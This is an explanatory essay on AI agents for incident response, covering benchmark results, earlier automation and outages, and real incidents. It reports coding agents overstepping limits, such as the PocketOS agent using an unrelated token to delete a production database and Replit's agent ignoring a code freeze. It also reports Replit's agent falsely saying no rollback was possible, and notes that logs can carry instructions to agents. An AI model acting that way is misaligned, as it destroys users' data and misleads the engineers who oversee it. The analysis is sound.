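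Thirteen of the SREGym problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks did not include. Without added noise, all three agents did much worse on these than on problems from the older benchmarks. The share of runs in which they got both steps right fell from 60.8% to 28.2% for Claude Code, from 63.7% to 17.9% for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, and from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex. The exact figures for the new failures are unreliable, since each comes from only 39 runs. Claude Code's rose to 48.7% when noise was added, but chance probably accounts for much of that increase, since noise is unlikely to help with a hard problem.

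In one of these problems, a disk returns occasional errors. STRATUS and Claude Code attributed the fault to the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk in any run.

Other problems are metastable failures, in which an overload continues after its original cause has gone. In one example, Clark and colleagues set a hotel-booking system to time out each request after only 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. They send it 3,000 requests a second and then briefly overload its processors. Requests start to time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the processors have recovered. If every request used all its retries, the system would face 93,000 attempts a second.

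To explain such a failure, an agent has to identify both the retry settings and the shortage of computing power that triggered the retries, but no agent identified both. The shop's payment incident could become this kind of failure. A rollback would remove the faulty cache, but the retries might keep payments slow until somebody limited them.

The agents were also not especially fast. Claude Code took almost 12 minutes on average to finish working on a problem in a quiet system, counting runs that hit the time limit as 30 minutes. That is nearly all of the 13 minutes of downtime that a 99.99% uptime promise allows in a quarter. Codex averaged just over six minutes but repaired fewer problems. An engineer who needs five minutes to reach a keyboard might be no slower than either agent, although the agents would start at once.

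### Sixty faults in an hour

Real incidents sometimes overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a running system and injected about 60 faults over an hour, followed by half an hour without new ones. Many of the faults were plausible changes to code or settings that had passed the usual tests, like the shop's payment release. On average, about six faults were active at once, with a peak of 11.

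Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. It is started every two minutes, and each time it receives the full history of alerts and has 110 seconds to work. It can read telemetry and code, restart programs, roll back releases, change settings and write patches. Each fault disappears by itself after 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent gets credit for a repair only if it finishes before then.

Tian and colleagues combine the results into a score from 0 to 100:

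$$\text{Score} = \frac{100\,(A + B + C)}{3N} \times \left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of faults. $A$ is the number that the agent correlated, meaning it correctly linked at least one of the fault's alerts to an incident. $B$ is the number that it both correlated and located, naming the responsible program and the faulty item, such as a particular setting. $C$ is the number that it correlated, located and repaired. Each step therefore counts only if the agent also completed the earlier ones for the same fault. $d$ is 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment, and 0 otherwise.

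Suppose an agent faces 60 faults. It correlates 40, locates 20 of those and repairs 3 of those 20. Its score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{40 + 20 + 3}{3 \cdot 60} = 35.$$

The total score is a poor guide to how well an agent repairs things. This agent scored 35, but its three repairs contributed less than two points, since it would have scored 33.3 without them. An agent that diagnosed every fault perfectly and repaired none would score 66.7. One forbidden operation would halve this agent's score to 17.5.

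Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of which use a language model. They ran each of those nine with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 had the best score, 41.3. It correlated 77.5% of the faults and located 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%, and no method repaired more than 2.4%.

Runbook, which uses no language model, came second with a score of 33.5. It follows a fixed table that links each kind of alert to one action, such as a rollback when too many requests fail. Keep-agent also relies on fixed rules to group the alerts, and uses the language model only for diagnoses and repair plans. The agents that made more of their own decisions did worse. Claude Code and Codex, for example, scored between 8.1 and 20.4.

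When the agents acted, they usually targeted a faulty program but applied a remedy that did not fix it. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them were on faults that it never repaired.

Two runs with the same kind of fault, a release that pointed to a bad program file, show why the choice of action matters. Keep-agent identified the fault and rolled back the release three minutes after the fault appeared, and the program recovered. Claude Code also identified the right program, but it first tried two settings changes and then a patch that the test's safety software rejected. It did not roll back the release until two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

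As faults accumulated, ReAct increased its incident reports from about 4 to more than 35 per two-minute turn, but it still rarely acted to repair the system.

### Did the agents make things worse?

No agent attempted a forbidden operation, but some of their actions affected programs outside the incident they were supposed to handle. With ReAct, 22% of actions did this on Kimi K2.5 and 35% on GPT-5.6 Luna. The rate was at or near zero with several other methods.

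Tian and colleagues also measured harm to users by counting requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. They expressed this count as a percentage of the count from a run with the same faults and no intervention. A result of 100% means the agent made no difference, and a higher result means it made things worse for users.

The results range from 77.4% to 150.5%. Of the 19 combinations of method and model (counting Runbook once), seven were above 100%, including Runbook at 111%. The worst was Kimi K2.5 with RAG, a method that makes one language-model call per turn and then carries out the resulting plan. Taken at face value, this combination left users with about 50% more bad requests than doing nothing.

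But this measure seems to vary a lot by chance. An agent called ORBIT never changed the system, so it should have scored 100%, but it scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. OpsMem took only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and still scored 124.3%. Either one of those actions was very damaging or the same faults can hurt users much more in one run than in another. Tian and colleagues compared each agent with a single recording of a run without intervention, so they cannot rule out the second explanation. With several such recordings, they could estimate how much the result varies when nobody acts.

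The out-of-scope actions are stronger evidence of risk because they do not depend on that comparison. The degradation figures are still a reason for a company to measure what happens to its users, as well as whether the agent closed the incident.

### Why the results differ so much

Agents repaired three quarters of the faults in SREGym and almost none in SRE-Marathon, but neither rate is a good forecast of how often they would succeed at the shoe shop.

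Tests with a single fault make the agent's job easier. The researchers tell the agent that something is wrong, so it does not have to decide whether an alert matters. The symptoms usually all come from one fault. Each test starts with a fresh system, so a mistake in one does not affect the next. SREGym avoids some of these problems by adding noise and a few combined failures, and agents did worse with each.

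SRE-Marathon is harder than most real shifts because Tian and colleagues designed it to put agents under stress, not to reproduce a typical hour. Its deadlines are especially severe. The fastest method's successful repairs took a median of almost seven minutes, and many faults disappear sooner than that. An engineer who took the typical five minutes to respond would miss some of them. The scoring is also strict, since a diagnosis that describes the right cause in the wrong words gets no credit. The ten methods tested don't include a team of human engineers, so nobody knows what score a good team would get.

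The choice of models probably lowered the scores too. Tian and colleagues kept each run under $8 and acknowledge that neither of their two models "is the most capable model available". Artificial Analysis has tested stronger models, but only on diagnosis.

Weaker models cannot explain the whole gap, though, because Kimi K2.5 appears in both tests. STRATUS used it to repair 40.4% of the SREGym problems in a quiet system. In SRE-Marathon, no method using Kimi K2.5 repaired more than 2.3% of the faults. The agents built around the model differed, but much of the drop must come from the test conditions.

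Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules. It repaired 50% of faults in runs with five faults, 18.3% in runs with ten and 0.6% in runs with about 60. This fits the worry that agents will handle ordinary incidents well and fail in the worst outages, when many things break at once, but the agent also had more time to repair faults in the shorter runs, because they stayed active until the end. A fairer comparison would vary the number of faults and give the agent the same time for each.

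## How does this differ from earlier waves of automation?

Runbook, which came second in SRE-Marathon, uses a fixed table of responses, which is an old kind of automation. Many such programs already change live systems at night without human approval. Agents add a new kind of risk only if they differ from these programs in ways that matter.

### From scripts to self-management

The simplest automation is a script, a short program that runs the commands an engineer would otherwise type. Google's handbook describes the stages of automation using the example of failover, the switch from a broken database to a copy. At first an engineer does this by hand. Then somebody writes a script, and later a general tool that every team can use. Eventually the database comes with its own failover program, and in the final stage it detects the fault and switches over on its own.

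Google's advertising team had to automate failover in 2009 because it had moved its databases to shared machines, where Google's scheduling software often moved programs once or twice a week, and a manual failover took 30 to 90 minutes. The team's new program, Decider, completed 95% of failovers in under 30 seconds, and the team spent 95% less time on routine tasks. But the team had to change all its applications to tolerate frequent short interruptions. Google adds that many of its services could not survive for long without automation, so this kind of dependence is much older than language models.

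Configuration management tools such as cfengine, Puppet and Chef did similar work for machine setup. An engineer describes how a machine should be configured, and the tool sets up hundreds of machines to match. For well-understood tasks, Google considers consistency the main benefit of automation, since nobody performs the same action in exactly the same way hundreds of times.

IBM wanted to go much further. In October 2001 it warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, configure and maintain. It proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described a manager program attached to each component. The manager would monitor the component, analyse the results, plan a change and carry it out, while people set only the goals.

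Kephart and Chess give an example that closely resembles the shoe shop's payment incident. An upgrade installs five new modules, and tests find faulty output from three of them. The system returns to the old version, uses its logs and its map of dependencies to identify which module caused the problem, and sends a report to a developer. Kephart and Chess also expected people to hand over authority in stages. Programs would first collect information, then suggest actions, and finally make low-level decisions, which is roughly the progression from L1 to L4.

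### The reconciliation loop

Part of IBM's vision became routine in Kubernetes. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat. A controller repeatedly checks the actual state against the desired state and acts to reduce any difference. Engineers call this a reconciliation loop.

Suppose the shop wants four copies of its catalogue program running. The controller keeps counting the copies and corrects the number regardless of why it is wrong. If one copy crashes, the controller counts three and starts another. If somebody starts a fifth by mistake, it removes one.

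Kubernetes uses many simple controllers, each with a narrow job, instead of one large program. Labels show which controller is responsible for which copies of a program, so that one controller doesn't delete another's work. The system may never reach a stable state, because controllers keep reacting to each other's changes, but Kubernetes is designed to work this way.

An autoscaler is a loop that also adjusts the wanted number. A common rule is

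$$n_{\text{new}} = \left\lceil n \cdot \frac{m}{m^*} \right\rceil,$$

where $n$ is the current number of copies, $m$ is their average load, $m^*$ is the target load, and the brackets mean rounding up. If four copies are using 90% of their processors and the target is 60%, the autoscaler asks for six. It would ask for six even if the extra load consisted entirely of retries, because the formula has no place for the cause.

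A reconciliation loop also depends on somebody choosing the right desired state. If the shop's configuration specifies the faulty payment release, the controller will replace every crashed copy with another copy of the same release. Deciding to return to the previous version requires a diagnosis, which is the work operations agents take on.

### How agents cause configuration drift

An agent that changes the real system but not the recorded configuration can conflict with a reconciliation loop. Suppose the shop's agent responds to the memory problem by calling the cloud provider directly and raising the payment machine's memory to 8 GB, while the Terraform file still specifies 4 GB.

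Terraform treats its files as the correct version. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Terraform reverses changes made outside those files the next time somebody applies the files. An engineer who adds an unrelated firewall rule a week later could therefore shrink the machine again and restart the incident. Terraform's preview would list the change, but the engineer might not read that far.

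New resources are harder to find. If the agent creates an extra copy of the database, Terraform has no record of it and doesn't show it in the preview. The shop could keep paying for the copy, which is full of customer data, without anyone knowing it exists.

Drift existed long before agents. Engineers at a major cloud provider told Yang, Guan and colleagues that they bypass the files to fix incidents quickly, tune performance and debug live systems. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift, adds that a resource can differ from its description from the start if a bug silently leaves out a setting. Agents can make the problem worse because they can make many more direct changes. An engineer may also remember an emergency fix the next morning, but an agent won't unless the surrounding software records it.

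Agents can also help repair drift. Yang, Guan and colleagues built NSync, which reads the cloud provider's log of changes, infers their purpose and edits the Terraform files to match. In tests on 372 cases of drift, NSync succeeded in 80% on one try, compared with 49% for an ordinary Claude agent. With three tries, the rates were 95% and 71%. These results are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better, but an engineer would still have to check the edits. Having the agent change the file in the first place is simpler, but there may not be time to review the change during an outage.

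### Narya and its short list of actions

Some earlier automation used statistical models as well as rules written by people. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, the Microsoft system with E4 evidence from 15 months in production. Narya predicts which physical machines in Azure will soon fail, using 51 hand-written rules and a statistical model trained on signals such as disk errors.

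It can then do nothing, stop placing new virtual machines on the suspect machine, move the running ones elsewhere, restart the underlying operating system, or send the machine for repair. Microsoft's engineers defined the permitted combinations of these actions in advance.

For each kind of warning, Narya assigned machines to different responses at random and counted the interruptions that followed. In some experiments, one group received no treatment. Later, Narya also used an algorithm that gradually favoured the more successful responses but kept trying the others. Its measure of success was the number of interruptions per 100 virtual machines per year:

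$$\text{interruption rate} = \frac{\text{interruptions}}{\text{total days of virtual-machine operation}} \times 365 \times 100.$$

Compared with Azure's earlier fixed plan, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware faults it covered by about 26%. Always choosing the best of the tested responses would have reduced them by 35%. Both figures are estimates for March 2020, and the monthly reductions mostly ranged from 20% to 40%.

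About 79% of the machines Narya flagged had the suspected fault, and it caught only 51% of the failures it was meant to predict. It still helped because several of its responses did little harm when a prediction was wrong. Moving a running virtual machine, for instance, usually causes only a brief pause. Narya also limited how many machines it could act on at once, which mattered when an outdated rule suddenly flagged a large number of them.

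Because the list was short, the engineers could compare many machines that had the same warning and received the same response. Even so, the median experiment took about a month to find the best response, and the longest took 140 days. Engineers would need far more data to show a benefit of the same size from an agent that composes a new plan for each incident. The experiments also corrected the engineers' expectations about restarting the operating system, which had looked promising in offline tests. When they tried it on 51 machines with disk errors, it did not work on any of them.

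Narya dealt only with failures in hardware and firmware (the software built into hardware), so it could not have helped with the shop's faulty cache. Microsoft has nevertheless kept developing the approach. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes a successor that began operating in 2024 and combines prediction, detection and repair.

### Six properties compared

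Narya is a useful middle case because it learns from data but cannot invent an action:

| Property | Script or controller | Narya | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its behaviour comes from | Code and settings that engineers can read | Written rules, a trained model and measured results | A language model's inference from its instructions and what it reads |
| Repeatability | High, except where timing matters | Limited, because it chooses partly at random, but with recorded probabilities | Limited, with no simple record of the odds |
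| What engineers can test in advance | Each part of the code, but not every interaction | Each response, through experiments | A sample of situations |
| Possible actions | Those that somebody programmed | A short list | Any sequence of steps that its tools and permissions allow |
| Can data act as instructions? | Only if the software has a flaw | No, although data affect its choices | Yes |
| Who can change its behaviour | People who edit the code or settings | Its engineers, and any change in the incoming data | Its operators, the model's supplier, and anyone whose text it reads |

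The NSync tests give a rough idea of how repeatable agents are. An agent that did exactly the same thing each time would gain nothing from extra tries, but the ordinary Claude agent's success rate rose from 49% with one try to 71% with three. If every try at every case had an independent 49% chance of success, the rate would have reached 87% (1 − 0.51³). The agent therefore failed some cases consistently and solved others on only some tries.

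Because of this variation, operators have to test an agent many times. An engineer who sees a script handle an empty list correctly can expect it to do so again, but an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Operators would need about 3,000 trials without a certain mistake to be 95% confident that the agent makes it less than once in 1,000 times (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Those trials would also have to resemble the incidents the agent will face.

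Ordinary automation is hard to test too. Kephart and Chess thought it would be "virtually impossible" to build test systems that matched the size and complexity of real ones.

### The case for agents, from Ashby's law

The strongest theoretical argument for agents comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. According to W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it must handle. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, applies this law to operations agents in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a reply to the developer Boris Tane's proposal that agents should be the first to respond to incidents.

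In its simplest form, the law is a matter of counting. Suppose there are $D$ possible disturbances and $R$ possible responses, and that different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response is the same. Then the number of outcomes, $O$, satisfies

$$O \ge \frac{D}{R}.$$

If the shop faces 12 kinds of fault and its automation can only restart a program, roll back a release or add machines, there must be at least four different outcomes, and the shop can work normally in only one of them. The automation would need 12 responses to reach that outcome every time.

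A table with 12 entries is easy to write, but a large service can fail in thousands of ways, many of which appear only after the next release. Zhao and colleagues consider fixed rules and scripts insufficient for many investigations because the connections between programs keep changing. Google's *AI in SRE* likewise argues that modern services have become too complex for "traditional, deterministic automation" to handle fully. IBM made much the same complaint in 2001. A language model can combine commands in ways that nobody listed in advance, so it can respond in far more ways than a table allows.

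However, a few broad responses can often cover many faults, contrary to the counting argument's assumption that each disturbance needs its own. A rollback can remove a runaway cache, a bad timeout or a broken program file without anyone knowing which of these the release contained. Narya also acts without knowing the exact cause.

Ashby's law also sets only the minimum number of responses a controller needs. A controller with thousands of possible responses may still choose the wrong one, as the agents in SRE-Marathon usually did.

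The argument is strongest for faults that nobody has prepared for. Fixed automation usually leaves those to people, so an agent should be compared with an on-call engineer who has just woken up.

Hochstein also points out that this variety makes a controller more complex and therefore harder for people to understand. If the controller fails to handle an outage, engineers have to work out what it did as well as what originally went wrong.

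### An empty value at Cloudflare

Simple programs can also do things nobody expected. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, lets customers use their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes. Cloudflare announces these prefixes to other networks so that traffic can reach the customer. If it withdraws a prefix, visitors can no longer reach those addresses.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup job that was meant to remove only prefixes awaiting deletion. The job's request included the field `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server returned the deletion list only if that field had a value, so it returned every prefix instead. The job took this as its deletion list and began deleting the prefixes.

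It ran for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. It had also removed related settings for around 300 of them, so customers could not restore service for those prefixes themselves. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline of the impact runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

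Cloudflare had written the job to make its network safer by automating the removal of prefixes, which employees had been doing by hand. Its engineers tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what would happen when the job made changes on its own.

Google had a similar accident years earlier. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes how an engineer tried to erase the disks in one rack of machines. A faulty query selected every machine in Google's content delivery network, which stores copies of data close to users, and the cleanup took two days.

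In both cases a program treated a request for a few items as a request for all of them. An agent might have noticed that deleting every customer's prefixes made no sense, whereas a script can check only for what somebody thought to include. But preventing this failure does not require a language model. Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker that stops changes that happen too quickly or affect too much of the network, as part of a wider engineering programme it has since completed.

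### How AWS's automation deleted its own addresses

The October 2025 outage of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, was more complicated. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two kinds of program kept those addresses up to date in its Northern Virginia region. A Planner regularly produced a new plan for distributing traffic, and three independent Enactors applied the plans.

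Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the previous one. On 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into long delays. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is AWS's:

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then gets stuck | Has not started | 99 |
| Keeps retrying | Applies plan 110 | 110 |
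| Applies plan 100, relying on its old check | Starts deleting very old plans | 100 |
| Has finished with this address | Deletes plan 100 | None |

The main DynamoDB address in the region no longer pointed to any servers. Deleting the active plan had also left every Enactor unable to apply a new one, so people had to repair the system by hand. AWS had used three Enactors to make the system more reliable, but this failure could not have happened with only one.

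Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then, the failure had spread to the service that launches virtual machines. Each physical server needed a lease to host new virtual machines, and it had to renew that lease regularly through a process that depended on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed leases that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. Recovering the leases took another three hours.

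New virtual machines could then start, but their network settings arrived late. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, and other automation responded by removing working capacity from service. Engineers ended this by switching off the automatic response.

AWS's timeline of the outage covers about 14 and a half hours. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, puts the disruption at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

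### Differences of degree and differences of kind

These outages weaken several claims about what is new about agents. Agents can act on outdated information, but so did the slow Enactor. Agents can also misread a signal, but so did a program described in Google's handbook, which took an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up. Engineers had left that disk unused on purpose, and the program wiped a whole database cluster, although Google had other copies. Fixed programs can also make an outage worse, interact in ways that nobody predicted and leave damage that only people can repair. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

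Agents differ from earlier automation in degree on all these points, but the difference can be large. A cleanup job can make mistakes only in its one task, while an agent with broad permissions can make them in any system it can reach.

A clearer difference is that an agent can carry out a plan no person has seen. Somebody at Cloudflare wrote the faulty request, and it sat in the company's code for two weeks before it ran, so a reviewer could in principle have caught it. An agent acting alone produces its plan during the incident. Planning at that point also lets it handle faults nobody prepared for, so a company cannot remove the risk without losing some of the benefit.

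Correcting an agent after an error is also different. AWS could find the outdated check in its code and change it, and Google observes that engineers have to fix such a bug only once. Operators can rewrite an agent's instructions, but the warnings Kim and colleagues added did not stop the errors. Operators can also reliably block a harmful action in the software around the model, but the model may make the same misjudgement in a form the block does not cover.

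The sharpest difference is that data can act as instructions to an AI agent because of how language models work. A model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same input, and it has to interpret logs to do its job. Ordinary software can have this problem too. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, that let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a certain piece of text, but this was a defect that an update could remove.

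In 2003, Kephart and Chess warned that attackers could manipulate the goals of self-managing systems, and that security researchers might have to prevent "the fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements". They were thinking mainly of attackers who tampered with an administrator's policies. To manipulate an AI operations agent, an attacker may only need to write a line that ends up in a log the agent reads.

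## What has gone wrong so far, and was the AI the cause?

The best-known accidents with agents so far involved no attacker. In three of them, an agent with write access reportedly deleted part of a live system, and people disagreed about whether the AI was to blame. All three agents were coding agents, not the dedicated operations agents that AWS and Microsoft sell, but they were doing operations work because they were changing live databases and cloud systems.

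### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The most recent case is the best documented, because both the customer and its cloud provider published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations and payments. Crane, its founder, describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday, 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using a coding tool called Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. (Anthropic supplied the model, but a different company makes Cursor.)

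The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that engineers use for tests. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. For that it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give commands to a cloud provider, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to the cloud provider, Railway, whose software carried it out immediately. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

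PocketOS's backups seemed to have disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy the company could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that Railway has since recovered all the data. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps its own off-site copies for disasters.

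Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) also announces a software change: when a program deletes a volume through the programming interface, users now have 48 hours to undo the deletion. Previously, only deletions made through Railway's website had this undo period.

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to certain operations, and that Railway did not warn PocketOS how much its token could do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. A token limited to one environment might not have helped, because PocketOS would still have had to give it access to the live service if it wanted to manage that service's web addresses. In that case, PocketOS would have needed a token restricted by operation, which is what Crane asks for.

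The case became famous for the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken an explicit rule against destructive commands. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation in front of it. The explanation fits what the agent did, but a model would probably produce a similar apology after almost any disaster. The commands the agent ran are better evidence. They show that written rules did not stop the deletion, but not what the model "knew" when it sent the request.

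### A false report at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He described the app in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code, a practice called vibe coding. After nine days, the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

SaaStr had not realised that Replit used the same database for development and for the live app. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its queries returned nothing. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes, and had repeated this eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no setting to enforce it.

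The agent then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The software engineer Vanlightly notes in an essay on repairing AI mistakes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also that it had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the agent lacked the facts and gave a confident answer anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin considered both possibilities. A person could have checked the documentation, which The Stack quotes as stating that a rollback also reverses database changes.

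The false claim could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, SaaStr might have abandoned recoverable data. During an outage, engineers rely partly on their tools' output to decide what to try next, and an agent that caused the damage may be their quickest source of information about it.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

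### Kiro and the 13-hour outage

The third case is the most disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI tools had caused at least two outages at AWS. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025, after engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the set of resources it was working on). A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

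Amazon replied publicly the next day that the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. (GeekWire adds that the region was in mainland China.) According to Amazon, computing, storage and database services kept working, and no customer contacted the company about the problem. Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or without one.

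Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* gives more of Amazon's case. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. The employee involved had "broader permissions than expected", and Amazon called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* explains that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad.

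The two versions conflict less than the headlines suggested. In both, an engineer was using Kiro, a role had too much access, and a service went down. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. In its statement, Amazon called the interruption "brief" but didn't say how long it lasted.

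Amazon called the claim of a second incident "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So Amazon was denying only that it was an AWS incident.

The deletion is likely but unconfirmed, and neither side's account is fully reliable. The newspaper has four sources, but they are all anonymous. Amazon has the logs, but it also sells Kiro, and it has not published a timeline like the one it released for the DynamoDB outage.

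### What "user error" leaves out

Even if Amazon's account is complete, it doesn't settle whether the AI was a cause. Amazon compares Kiro with a person or tool issuing the same command. In that comparison, the permissions fully explain what happened, because the command would have had the same effect whoever sent it. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times seem to be comparing Kiro with an engineer given the same task. That engineer could also have deleted the environment, but probably would have looked for a less destructive fix first.

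Zhao and colleagues' definition of a root cause favours Amazon, because somebody could have corrected the role before Kiro used it. But the definition doesn't show whether agents turn excessive permissions into outages more often than people do.

As one of its remedies, Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which lets a second person object to a bad plan as well as to a role with the wrong permissions. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

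The three deletions look similar when their parts are separated:

| | PocketOS | Replit | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Deleted a volume to fix a mismatched credential | Ran destructive commands after empty query results | Deleted and recreated an environment, according to the Financial Times's sources |
| Permissions it used | A token for the whole Railway account, found in an unrelated file | Direct access to the only database | Its operator's role, which was too broad |
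| Missing check | No confirmation or undo period for requests from programs | No enforcement of the code freeze | No second person had to approve |
| Backups | Seemed lost, but Railway recovered the data | A rollback worked, although the agent had ruled it out | No reports of lost data |

Either better permissions or a better choice by the agent would probably have prevented each of the three accidents, so it is hard to settle which was "the" cause. A more useful question is whether an ordinary script with the same permissions would have done the same damage.

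A script almost certainly would not have done what the agent did at PocketOS. When it met a mismatched credential in staging, it would have stopped with an error message instead of searching other files for a token and using it for another purpose. The token was already dangerous, but only if someone went looking for it. The incident is some of the best evidence that agents fail in ways that earlier automation did not.

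The case that the AI was the cause is weaker for Kiro, because the public doesn't know what task it had or what information it was given. In the Replit incident, SaaStr made the same mistake about the database that the agent may have made. But a script would not have started deleting records because a query came back empty, unless somebody had programmed it to.

None of this shows that agents are more dangerous than people. A human engineer at Google accidentally selected every machine in a network for erasure by using a faulty query. Abdelwahab argues that people understand the difference between production and staging and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going. That may be true, but it is one provider's impression, and Railway had reasons to emphasise the agent's role.

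### When the agent only gave advice

An agent can contribute to an outage without any write access. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal Amazon document that the Financial Times had seen in two versions. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. That reference was removed before the meeting the document was prepared for.

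Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems allowed one team's error to spread too far.

"Unrelated" is an odd word here, because the engineer acted on the tool's advice, which makes the tool part of the chain of events. But the case is poor evidence of a new kind of failure, since the engineer could have read the old wiki and made the same mistake. The tool may have made the mistake more likely if it didn't show how old the wiki page was. An L1 agent at the shoe shop could likewise recommend a rollback procedure that the shop had replaced a year earlier.

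According to Roytburg, the executive in charge of the site told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the site's most critical parts. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

### Mistakes that recur

Several of these accidents began with a destructive shortcut. Deleting something and rebuilding it is often a reasonable repair. Engineers do this with broken test machines, because a new one takes minutes to create and the old one holds nothing of value. If the shoe shop's agent recreates a machine that displays the catalogue, customers may not notice, but if it recreates the database with the same kind of command, the orders are gone. The agent has to know which resources hold the only copy of something, and their names may not reveal it.

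Agents also misjudge the scope of an action. The agent at PocketOS later explained that it had assumed a deletion from staging would affect only staging. An error in Cloudflare's cleanup job had a similar result, so the problem is not unique to language models, but a reviewer could have found Cloudflare's error in the code before it ran.

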